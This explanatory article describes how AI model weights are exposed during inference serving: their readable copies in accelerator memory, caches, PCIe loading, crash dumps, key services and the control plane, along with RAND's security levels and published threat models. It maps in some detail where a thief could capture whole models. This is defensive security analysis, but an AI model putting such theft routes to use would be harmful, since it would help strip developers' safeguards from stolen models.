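# Inference serving and the exposure of model weights

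## Why must weights be readable in memory to serve a model?

Inference serving means running a trained artificial-intelligence model to answer users' requests. The most valuable part of such a system is the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its answers. Some developers publish their weights, while others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep those of their leading models secret. Weights are harder to keep secret on a machine that runs the model than on one that only stores it. Stored weights can stay encrypted, so a thief who copies the file without the key cannot use it. But to run the model, the processor must multiply the weights by numbers derived from the user's request, which requires the weights to be decrypted. Every machine that runs the model therefore holds at least part of it in readable form for as long as the service lasts.

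### The forward pass

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. The main operation in a layer is a matrix multiplication, y = Wx, where x is the incoming list, W is a table of weights and y is the outgoing list. Each number in y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. After the last layer, the model has a score for every possible next token. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each pass through all the layers is called a forward pass, and a 500-token answer takes roughly 500 forward passes.

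A chip cannot compute a model's output correctly from weights encrypted with a standard cipher. Suppose one row of W holds 2 and −3, and the input is 5 and 1. The output is 2 × 5 − 3 × 1 = 7. If the cipher turns the two weights into 181 and 94, the chip can still do the arithmetic, but the result is 181 × 5 + 94 × 1 = 999, which has no usable relation to 7. Decrypting 999 does not recover 7, because ordinary ciphers are designed to destroy the regularities that addition and multiplication depend on.

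The computation that runs a model needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but the white paper describes them as too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

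Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest are kept on a disk or in other storage. Data in transit travel over a network or a cable. Data in use sit in the working memory of a machine that is computing with them.

Encryption works well for weights in storage or in transit, because storing or moving a file requires no arithmetic on its contents. A developer can encrypt the weights once, copy the file anywhere and keep the key separately. To run the model, however, the machine must first obtain the key and decrypt the weights. From then on, secrecy depends on controlling who and what can read the memory, which hardware-isolated environments exist to enforce.

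The arithmetic requires readable weights only inside the processor, at the moment of multiplication. A machine could keep its memory encrypted and decrypt each piece as the processor reads it. Some ordinary processors do this, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list memory encryption among the protections that hardware isolation provides. However, *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in memory, reports that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which run large models, leave the contents of their memory in plaintext even in their confidential modes, which only restrict who may read it. The paper explains that each forward pass reads the weights again, so decryption would slow every read. Keeping weights readable in memory is therefore an engineering trade-off rather than a mathematical requirement, and future hardware might handle it differently.

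### The accelerator, its memory and the host

Large models run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Each accelerator is attached to a host, an ordinary computer with its own processor, operating system and memory. The accelerator has its own memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of memory chips right next to the accelerator's processor.

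*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) roughly compares one HBM stack with a standard memory module. Their capacities are similar, at 48 GB and 64 GB respectively, but the stack can deliver 1,638 GB per second and the module only 51 GB per second.

That gap matters because generating text consists largely of reading weights. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. To produce a single token, the GPU must read all 140 GB of weights, and it moves less than 1.4 GB of other data. But in long conversations, the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for earlier tokens, can rival or exceed the weights in size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Even then, the chip uses the weights once per step and must fetch them again for the next.

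Cerebras and Groq, two chip companies, tried designs that kept the weights even closer to the arithmetic, in the small, fast memory within the processor. Ma and Patterson note that language models soon outgrew this memory and that both companies later had to add external memory.

### A terabyte of weights on one machine

A model's size in memory is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes. The running example from here on is a model with one trillion weights at one byte each, or 1 TB. This size is realistic, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters (a near-synonym for weights). Mistral (2026), a French developer, lists its openly published Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion.

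AMD sells a platform that would hold the example model, with eight MI300X accelerators that have 192 GB of HBM each, or about 1.5 TB in all. Spread evenly, the weights would take 125 GB on each accelerator and leave about 536 GB across the machine for the KV cache and other working data. *BOOST* (2026) puts the cache of DeepSeek R1, a model with 670 GB of weights, at 1 GB per user at a context of 32,000 tokens. If the example model needed as much, the machine could serve around 500 users at once at that context length.

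The memory needed also depends on the number format. At two bytes per weight the same model would need 2 TB and no longer fit, and at half a byte it would need only 500 GB. NVIDIA's deployment notes, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, list one machine with eight H200 accelerators for the 675-billion-weight Mistral Large 3 at one byte per weight, and a more compressed version for the older H100 and A100.

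The AMD figures also show why the weights stay in the accelerators' memory once loaded. Each accelerator can read its HBM at up to 5.3 TB per second, so it can read its 125 GB of weights in about 24 milliseconds, enough for some 40 forward passes a second. The link between the host and each accelerator carries 128 GB per second in total, or about 64 GB per second in each direction. If the accelerators had to fetch their weights from the host for every token, each pass would take about two seconds, and a 500-token answer would take about sixteen minutes instead of about twelve seconds. These times assume theoretical peak speeds, but the ratio of roughly eighty to one matters more than the exact times.

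A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a token passes through only a few of them. Mistral Large 4, for example, uses 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion weights at a time. This reduces how many weights must be read per token but hardly helps keep the weights secret. The choice of experts depends on the token, and requests from many users together use most of the experts, so the operator keeps all of them loaded in memory.

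Serving software therefore copies the weights from the host to HBM when the service starts and leaves them there. Jain and colleagues point out that the weights never change during serving, so an attacker who can observe the memory or its connections can capture them at any time. The attacker can also combine partial captures from repeated observations.

New hardware may move the weights elsewhere. *Who Needs DRAM?* proposes streaming them to the chip from a loop of optical fibre. Ma and Patterson favour high-bandwidth flash, which would offer about ten times the capacity of HBM and suits weights because they don't change during inference. Flash keeps its contents without power, so unless the designers added encryption, someone who removed the part from the machine could still read the weights.

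### When one machine is too small

A 3 TB model would fill two of the AMD machines almost completely and leave little room for the KV cache, so an operator would probably use three. There are two basic ways to divide it, and large systems combine them:

- Each accelerator can hold a strip of every matrix. It computes its part of each multiplication, and the accelerators then exchange partial results to complete the layer.
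- Each machine can hold a run of consecutive layers. The first machine sends its output to the second, which continues the forward pass.

Ma and Patterson call this division sharding and note that it requires frequent, small messages between chips. In both arrangements, the machines exchange intermediate results while the weights stay in place. A thief who gets into one of three machines finds about a third of the model, but those weights are as readable as they would be on a single machine. Together, the three machines hold one complete working copy, or replica.

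### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND on the theft of weights, explains why weights deserve more protection than other parts of an AI system. Weights condense the data, research and computing power that went into training, all of which someone would need to reproduce the model from scratch. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

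A thief who has the weights also needs computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is small, many employees have to know it, and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

With these, the thief can use the model without the developer's safeguards. Safeguards external to the weights, such as request filters, monitoring and account suspension, no longer apply. The model may also have learned to refuse some requests in training, but the thief can train it further to weaken those refusals or to make it better at a chosen task. The thief also pays nothing to the developer. Jain and colleagues stress the commercial side, noting that a competitor could serve the stolen model at negligible marginal cost.

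Stolen weights have limited value to a thief, who still needs a machine with something like eight large accelerators to run the example model and does not receive the developer's next version. But the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It also suggested, as a possibility and not as a finding, that even a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. If so, sharding protects a model less than the fraction of weights in each shard implies.

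### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from the same report. RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Each vector is a distinct way for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and they range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. RAND also defined five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), based on their resources, and matched them with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should probably withstand the corresponding class of attacker, and each level includes the security measures of the levels below it.

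| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encryption in storage and over untrusted networks, on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Stronger encryption in storage; keys in a dedicated management system; no readable weights over public or unencrypted channels |
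| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few, centrally managed storage locations; staff access only through interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, when available; hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

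Confidential computing, which processes data in a hardware-isolated environment that the machine's operator cannot inspect, first appears at SL4. At SL1 through SL3, encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, while access rules, monitoring and guarded buildings protect the copy in memory. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production.

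The levels are based more on judgement than on measurement. RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and its scores for the feasibility of each attack are rough averages of their opinions. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures sufficient against every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says the levels are not a standard, but they have become a common reference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use SL4 and SL5 to describe what dangerous models require, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the scheme to the know-how behind models, with 44 attack vectors.

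SL5, the top level, is difficult to apply to serving. RAND's summary of SL5 calls for weights to stay on a network with no connection to the outside world "except for production use", which includes answering the public. RAND concluded that companies could not yet reach SL5, and that serving models at that level would require further research. It recommended developing sealed devices, similar to those that banks use to guard cryptographic keys, with an interface narrow enough to run a model without releasing its weights.

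## What path do the weights take through a serving system, and who can reach them?

Security engineers often map a system with a data-flow analysis. They list the processes that handle data, the places that store it and the flows between them. They then mark the trust boundaries, where one side does not rely on the other to behave well, and work out what someone on the far side of each boundary could read or change.

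A serving system has two main paths. The weights travel from the developer's storage into the accelerators' memory, while users' requests travel from the internet to the model and back. The paths meet in the inference engine, the program that loads the weights, groups requests and runs the model. vLLM and SGLang are widely used inference engines. The simplest case to follow is the 1 TB example model on one machine with eight accelerators and no hardware isolation.

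### From storage to the host

A finished model is first stored as a checkpoint, a set of files that contain its weights. The training machines normally write these files unencrypted, so a plaintext copy exists before serving begins. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer destroy this copy after encrypting the weights for serving, because it may be easier to steal than the encrypted copy. An insecure backup creates the same risk.

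Serving a model creates multiple versions and copies of its weights. An operator may need one version at one byte per weight and another at half a byte, or versions split across different numbers of accelerators. Sending 1 TB from a central store to each of a hundred machines would move 100 TB, so operators commonly cache copies in each region and on the machines' own disks, which also makes restarts faster. A machine that stopped serving a model months ago still has its cached copy unless someone has deleted it.

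Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat even the theft of encrypted weights as a risk, because the thief can keep the file until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

### Decryption and loading

Where the weights are decrypted determines which programs can read them. With ordinary disk encryption, the operating system decrypts the file whenever an authorised program reads it. This protects the weights from someone who steals the disk, but not from someone with an administrator's account on the running host. The engine can instead decrypt the file in its own memory, which other ordinary programs cannot read. The operating system still can, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones. For accelerators with built-in isolation, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the host passes along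 encrypted data that it cannot read.

Weights pass through host memory in readable form unless the accelerator decrypts them, and they can stay there after loading. Operating systems keep recently read files in spare memory, and some engines move weights back to host memory while a model is idle.

The weights move from host memory into HBM over PCIe, the link between the host and each accelerator. Jain and colleagues measured PCIe traffic on a small test system whose link could carry 32 GB per second. Traffic peaked at about 6 GB per second while the weights loaded and stayed low afterwards. At 6 GB per second, each accelerator's 125 GB share of the example model would take about 21 seconds to load.

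Someone who only listens on the link can therefore record the whole model only during those seconds, which recur whenever the service restarts. Later, an attacker with a modified driver may still be able to use the idle link to read the weights back out of HBM.

### Workers and the links between them

The engine usually starts one worker process per accelerator, and each worker loads its own shard. According to Jain and colleagues, vLLM leaves memory management to PyTorch, a general machine-learning library that reserves large blocks of accelerator memory, and the accelerator's runtime and driver map those blocks onto physical memory. Malicious code in any of these layers could read the worker's 125 GB shard. The eight workers typically run under the same account on the same operating system, so an attacker who controls one can often reach the others.

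The accelerators also exchange data directly. Within a machine or rack, NVIDIA's chips use a link called NVLink. Between racks, operators use networks with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. These links normally carry only intermediate results, so the larger danger is the memory they can reach. A badly configured link may let a neighbouring machine read weights it should not have access to. In a cloud, the provider runs the switches, and several customers' traffic may cross them.

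Intermediate results can also reveal weights in principle. The row of weights 2 and −3 from the earlier example turns the input (5, 1) into 7 and the input (1, 1) into −1. Anyone who sees both inputs and both outputs has two equations in two unknowns and can solve for the weights. A real matrix has thousands of columns, so solving for its weights requires thousands of independent inputs. The links also rarely expose the input and output of a single matrix, because other operations occur between them. Recovering weights this way would therefore be much harder than reading them from memory.

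### The path of a request

A request arrives over an encrypted connection at a gateway, which checks the account, applies usage limits and may screen the content. A scheduler picks a replica with free capacity. There, the engine's front end turns the text into tokens and adds the request to a batch. The workers then run the forward passes. The answer returns through the engine and the gateway, often after passing another filter.

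In most services the gateway decrypts the request. *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024), a study of isolated environments for language models, points out that a user whose encrypted connection ends at the gateway may be unable to check which machine processes the request. Other services keep the request encrypted past the gateway. According to *Security Model*, a description of a hosted service by the Canadian model developer Cohere, the customer's software encrypts each request so that only the isolated environment running the model can decrypt it.

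The gateway does not need the weights in either arrangement. Someone who controls it gets prompts and outputs, which may help to train an imitation of the model, but does not get the model. The two paths meet only in the workers, behind the gateway.

The boundary between the gateway and the engine is important because the engine has to interpret data from strangers in programs that run next to readable weights. If a software flaw lets a request run code there, anyone who can use the public interface can reach the weights. Hardware isolation does not remove this risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how the isolated program parses its input can let an attacker take control inside the isolated environment.

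### Disaggregated serving and distributed experts

Large services often divide the work further through disaggregated serving, in which one group of machines processes prompts and another generates tokens. A model passes all of a prompt's tokens through each layer together, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it processes the prompt, while memory speed limits how fast it generates the answer. If one machine does both, a long prompt can delay other users' answers.

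Each group needs all the weights. The split need not increase the total number of machines, but a service that could have run on one replica now needs at least two. The split also means that the KV cache built from the prompt has to move to the machine that generates the answer. At the 1 GB per user assumed earlier, a 400-gigabit-per-second network link moves one user's cache in about 20 milliseconds at best.

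The cache reveals more about the user's conversation than about the model. But the fast link it requires between machines could also carry the entire 1 TB model in about 20 seconds. A limit on outgoing data therefore works better at the edge of the facility, where normal traffic is mostly text, than between these machines.

In a mixture-of-experts model, operators can also spread the experts over many machines. In each layer, the machine handling a token sends the intermediate results to the machines that hold the chosen experts, which send their results back. This lets each expert serve more users every time the accelerator reads its weights.

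Suppose that 960 GB of the example model consists of experts and the other 40 GB consists of parts that every token uses. Eight machines could each hold the common parts and an eighth of the experts, for a total of 160 GB per machine. Together they would hold 1.28 TB of readable weights, whereas eight complete replicas would hold 8 TB. Spreading the experts reduces what a thief could get from a single machine to 16% of the model in this example, but it requires much more traffic between machines. Some operators also copy heavily used experts to additional machines during service, and then the internal network does carry weights.

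### The control plane

Other systems, which engineers call the control plane, determine what happens to weights and requests but do not normally handle either. An orchestrator, commonly Kubernetes, sets which program runs on which machine and which files and credentials each program receives. A deployment pipeline builds and installs new versions of the engine. Servers usually also contain a small management computer that lets staff restart the server or replace its low-level software remotely.

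Someone who controls these systems can run a modified engine with the same access to the weights, so they don't need to find a flaw in the original. In a cloud, they can also use the administration interfaces to duplicate services and change their security policies. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a developer keeps encrypted weights and their key with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. An attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the file, give themselves permission to use the key and decrypt the weights without accessing an accelerator.

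Logs and crash dumps both carry data out of the serving system. Logs normally contain prompts and outputs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Bedrock, a service offering models from several developers, keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and suspicious traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days. An attacker who obtains such a log gets users' data but not the weights. Crash dumps are more dangerous for the weights. When a program fails, the system may save its memory, which can include weights, to a file so that engineers can find the fault. That file may then go to a diagnostic store that many more people can open. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list memory dumps among the accelerator functions that an isolated environment must disable.

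Some operators remove administrator access altogether. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes the engine behind Bedrock as having no remote login tools or consoles and accepting only signed software updates. The services that handle weights also produce signed measurements of the software they run. All Bedrock models now run on Mantle, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. This design prevents an administrator from logging in and copying memory, but whoever can approve and sign an update can still change the code. AWS staff also have no general access to its ordinary rented servers. AWS acknowledges that, in rare cases, its staff therefore cannot diagnose a fault on the machine and must reproduce it with the customer's help.

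### The boundaries in one table

The table covers a conventional system without hardware isolation. "Operator" means whoever runs the machines, which may or may not be the developer.

| Boundary | Who controls each side | Are weights in plaintext there? | What a compromise yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training machines and checkpoint store | Developer; developer or cloud provider | Yes, until the developer encrypts them | All weights, if the thief finds a plaintext copy |
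| Checkpoint store and regional or local caches | Developer or cloud provider; operator | No, if the files stay encrypted | Encrypted files, useless without the key |
| Key service and host | Developer or cloud provider; operator | No, only the key crosses | All weights, in combination with an encrypted copy |
| Engine and the host's operating system or hypervisor | Whoever deploys the engine; operator | Yes, at least during loading | All weights on the machine, and the ability to change code |
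| Host and accelerator | Operator; operator, with the chip maker's software | Yes | The machine's weights, if someone records the loading |
| Accelerator and accelerator | Operator on both sides, sometimes with other customers on the same links | Yes in memory, rarely on the link | Intermediate results, or a shard if the link gives access to memory |
| Machine and machine | Operator on both sides, with the network often in other hands | Yes in memory; on the network only when experts move | KV caches and intermediate results; a shard if weights move or memory is reachable |
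| Internet and gateway | User; service operator | No | Prompts and outputs only |
| Gateway and engine | Service operator on both sides | Yes, on the engine's side | Outputs only, or a shard and more if a request can run code |
| Control plane and every machine | Administrators and build systems; operator | No | The ability to change code, and through it all weights |

The last column assumes that the example model fits on one machine. If an operator splits a larger model over several machines, someone who compromises one machine gets only the weights it holds. The control plane can still reach all the weights, and so can the key service if one key protects the whole file. These two boundaries therefore deserve close attention even though little data crosses them.

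### Three parties and four arrangements

The parties involved depend on where the model runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three. The model owner, usually the developer, wants to keep the weights and architecture secret. The data owner is the user, who wants to keep inputs and outputs secret. The service provider supplies the computing, either by renting out bare infrastructure on which the model owner builds a service or by running the entire inference service itself. In their analysis, no party has to trust the others with its secrets.

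One company often plays two of these roles. The next table shows who typically has control in four arrangements. There is a trust boundary wherever the name changes as you read down a column.

| Layer | Developer's own data centre | Rented machines | Cloud's model service | Customer's site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Developer | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Customer or contractor |
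| Hypervisor and host management | Developer | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Customer or contractor |
| Inference engine | Developer | Developer | Cloud provider | Developer supplies it, operator launches it |
| Keys for the weights | Developer | Developer, often in the cloud's key service | Cloud provider | Separate key service under the developer's policy |
| Gateway and logs | Developer | Developer | Cloud provider | Customer |

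A developer that serves a model from its own data centre is both model owner and service provider. The remaining boundaries are between its departments, its contractors and its hardware suppliers. An insider may still be dangerous, but no other company needs to run a machine that holds the weights.

On rented machines, a boundary separates the hypervisor from the engine. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* says that no AWS employee or system can log in to these hosts or read a customer's memory. Outsiders cannot easily check such promises, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party has reviewed this one. The developer's own staff, however, can normally log in to the machines the developer rents. Customers could already configure a machine to shut out their own administrators, but they could not verify that it was running in that configuration until AWS (2025) introduced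 signed evidence of the software on rented machines, including those with accelerators.

In a cloud's model service, the cloud provider also runs the inference engine. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Bedrock has one deployment account per model developer in each region. AWS owns these accounts, copies the developer's inference and training software into them, and gives the developer no access. This protects customers' prompts from the developer, but it also prevents the developer from inspecting the machines that run its model. The developer has to rely on AWS's controls and contract to protect the weights.

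The same model can be served by its developer or by a cloud provider. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two ways to buy Claude through Amazon. In one, Anthropic operates the inference stack, while AWS handles sign-in and billing and supplies infrastructure. In the other, Bedrock, AWS operates the stack. The two use separate pools of computing capacity, and Anthropic's direct service uses a third. Customers may notice little difference in the answers, but their choice determines which company's engineers control the inference engine.

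Model weights are hardest for their owner to protect when the model is served on a customer's site, as Google offers for Gemini. Shirodkar (2025), a Google vice-president, announced that Gemini would run on customers' premises on NVIDIA systems, which they could buy through Google or other channels. He added that the underlying product also comes in a version cut off from outside networks. In this arrangement, the customer, who owns the data, may also be the service provider, so the developer wants to keep the weights from the party that physically holds the machine.

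For this case, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the three roles into seven. The platform operator, for example, runs the hardware and keeps the service available but is not allowed to see readable weights or their keys. A separate authority releases the keys to a machine that proves it runs approved software. The design aims to stop a host administrator from reading memory and an intruder from copying readable weights off the disk. However, NVIDIA excludes physical attacks, which a customer is better placed to attempt than almost anyone else. The developer must rely on contracts, inspections or the customer's lack of expertise for protection against them.

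### Where published threat models draw the line

A threat model states which attackers a defence should stop and what the defence assumes. Published threat models for serving differ most in their assumptions about the host. Jain and colleagues trust the processor, operating system, hypervisor, drivers and serving software of the machine that runs the model. They defend against an attacker who listens on the PCIe link, one who controls a different host on the same infrastructure, and one who controls a neighbouring accelerator. Their defence, CloakLM, scrambles the arrangement of weights in memory, so it fails against anyone who can read the operating system's record of where each piece went.

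Confidential computing starts from nearly the opposite assumption. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model, the attacker may control the host, the network and the storage, and only the isolated environment remains trustworthy. Chrapek and colleagues similarly assume that a company running models in a cloud trusts the hardware, but not the operating system, the cloud provider or the provider's administrators.

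CloakLM's assumption suits a developer that runs the host in its own data centre and worries about technicians or other equipment nearby. It is harder to justify on rented machines, where the cloud provider owns both the hypervisor and the physical links. A provider that wanted the weights could get them through the hypervisor, which CloakLM trusts. The assumption still makes sense if the feared attacker is another customer or a single dishonest technician, rather than the provider as a whole.

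Similar hardware boundaries can also protect different things. Cohere runs the inference server inside an isolated environment and treats the host, the hypervisor, Kubernetes, the load balancer and its own staff as untrusted. It promises to protect only prompts and responses. The environment may well make the weights harder to steal too, but a service can keep its users' data private while readable copies of the weights exist elsewhere, such as in a cache. A company that wants to protect weights must therefore trace their path separately.

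These models are least useful for serving across several machines. Chrapek and colleagues exclude it, partly because every extra host adds hardware and software that someone must trust. That was reasonable for the models they tested, which had 7 and 13 billion weights, but it leaves out many of the largest models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device attached to the host and leave the links between accelerators out of scope. According to Jain and colleagues, NVIDIA's confidential mode can encrypt NVLink traffic, across an entire rack in the Vera Rubin NVL72 system, but it does not cover the networks between racks. Such a rack has ample memory for the 1 TB example. A service that spreads its experts or its two stages over several racks would need additional encryption on those networks, and its protection would be incomplete if even one machine lacked isolation.

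## Why does serving at scale spread the weights across machines and operators?

A popular model is stored on many more machines than a rarely used one, because demand sets the number of replicas. An operator estimates how many tokens per second users will want at the busiest hour, divides by the output of one replica and adds spares for failures. A fleet of 10,000 accelerators, with eight in each machine, has 1,250 machines. If each machine holds one replica of the 1 TB example model, the fleet holds 1,250 TB of readable weights, and a thief could copy the full model from any one machine.

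### Batches, number formats and the replica count

A replica's output depends heavily on how many users share it, because each read of the weights serves every request in the batch. On the AMD machine, that read takes about 24 milliseconds. With 100 users at 1 GB of KV cache each, reading the caches adds about 2 milliseconds, and the replica produces about 3,850 tokens per second, or 39 per user. With 500 users, reading the caches adds about 12 milliseconds, which lowers each user's rate to 28 tokens per second but raises the total to about 14,000.

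SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, notes from a chip-benchmarking project, describe this as a balance between interactivity (the speed each user sees) and throughput (the total across all users). Throughput largely determines the cost per token.

The table applies this calculation to a demand of 4.8 million tokens per second, except in the second row, where demand is twice as high. It counts only the time spent reading memory. Arithmetic and communication between chips would lower the real output, especially with large batches.

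| Case | Accelerators per replica | Users per replica | Tokens per second per replica | Replicas needed | Readable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight, small batches | 8 | 100 | 3,850 | 1,250 | 1,250 TB |
| The same with twice the demand | 8 | 100 | 3,850 | 2,500 | 2,500 TB |
| One byte per weight, large batches | 8 | 500 | 14,000 | 340 | 340 TB |
| Half a byte per weight, large batches | 8 | 1,000 | 28,000 | 170 | 85 TB |
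| Half a byte per weight, small replicas | 4 | 250 | 7,000 | 680 | 340 TB |

Larger batches are both cheaper and safer, because they reduce the number of copies of the weights. Lower precision frees memory, and if the operator uses that memory to serve more users on each replica, it needs fewer replicas. If the operator instead fits each replica onto four accelerators, the number of replicas increases. Filling all 10,000 accelerators this way would create 2,500 copies. Each copy would also be half the size, so a thief could move it in half the time.

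Large batches require many simultaneous users. In a mixture-of-experts model, a larger batch uses more of the experts, so the machine has more weights to read. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that such a model therefore needs far more users than a dense model to reach the same economies of scale. This puts a small private installation at a disadvantage.

### DeepSeek's fleet in February 2025

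Few developers disclose the size of their serving fleets. One of the most detailed accounts comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and covers 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025. DeepSeek publishes the weights of the models it was serving, so they were not secret, but its figures show how much hardware a popular service needed at the time.

According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces the account, DeepSeek ran its V3 and R1 models on an average of 226.75 machines, with a peak of 278, each with eight H800 GPUs. In a day, they processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Atlas Cloud reports that each machine averaged about 73,700 input tokens per second for prompts, or 14,800 output tokens per second for answers. At those speeds, the day's work required a little over 95 machines for prompts and a little over 131 for answers.

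Those speeds are plausible. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a separate implementation on twelve machines with eight H100 GPUs each. That implementation reached 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per machine on 2,000-token prompts.

DeepSeek had far fewer complete copies of its model than machines. A machine with eight H800s has 640 GB of memory, but the model needs 670 GB, so DeepSeek had to spread each copy over several machines. The LMSYS test used separate groups of machines for prompts and answers, so its twelve machines held at least two copies. If DeepSeek had used groups of the same size, its 227 machines would have held about 38 complete copies, with some readable weights on every machine.

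At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU per hour, the fleet cost $87,072 a day. DeepSeek calculated that it would have earned $562,027 a day if it had billed every token at R1's price, which gives the widely reported 545% margin over cost. However, ThePrint's *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* reports DeepSeek's warning that its actual revenue was substantially lower because V3 was cheaper and many services were free.

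The leading fleets of late 2026 are probably much larger. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At DeepSeek's $2 per accelerator-hour, that would rent about 270,000 accelerators around the clock, or some 34,000 eight-accelerator machines. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because chips differ in price and speed, the sum may include other costs, and Anthropic serves several models. It also excludes the copies that Anthropic runs for its own staff. Despite efficiency gains, Anthropic's serving costs rose about 2.3-fold in a year, while its revenue rose fourteenfold.

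### Regions, chips and power

One reason for operators to serve from several places is to shorten response times. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 10,000 kilometres away adds roughly a tenth of a second to each exchange. Someone waiting twelve seconds for a 500-token answer would hardly notice. But an agent, a program in which the model works through a task in many steps, might make 50 calls in a row, which would add five seconds to the task.

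Operators will send requests farther away to find free capacity. AWS now routes requests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models between its Regions (separate clusters of data centres) to raise throughput and lower costs, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). Dickens reports in *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* that more than 25 Regions offer these models. The weights may be in fewer Regions, since a request from one Region can run in another.

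Sharing capacity across Regions can reduce the number of copies. If two Regions each need 800 replicas by day and 300 by night, and it is day in one when it is night in the other, separate fleets would need 1,600 replicas, while a shared one would need 1,100. Rules about where data may go limit the savings. AWS lets customers keep their requests within one geography, such as the United States. It also offers two of the GPT-5.6 models in a pair of Regions for US government work, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

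Shortages of chips and power push developers towards more suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock-market listing, said customer demand consistently exceeds the available compute. The company uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD. It has contracts for capacity with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda, and leases TPU equipment from Broadcom. Anthropic says it matches each workload to the most suitable chip and that the variety makes its service more resilient.

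Anthropic also wants to depend less on the big clouds, which compete with it. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) describes Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners provide the land, power and data-centre operations while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. This gives Anthropic more control over the machines but brings in more companies whose staff work near them.

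The supplier list does not show how many companies' machines hold Claude's weights. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource for training, research and serving, and does not disclose how much goes to each. Some suppliers may never receive the weights. For example, *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership* (Kelly, 2026) reports a contract for CPU work, which need not involve the weights.

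Suppliers can also leave. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports that either side may now cancel $34.9 billion of Lambda's contract, although Anthropic says it does not currently intend to. When a supplier that has served a model leaves, someone has to make sure no cached weights remain on its disks.

### Hosting on customers' premises

Some customers cannot or will not send their data to an outside data centre. NVIDIA describes most inference as a compromise between developers, who protect their models by keeping them behind cloud services, and businesses, which want to process data in places they control. NVIDIA sells hardware intended to resolve this conflict, but the demand exists whether or not its description is accurate.

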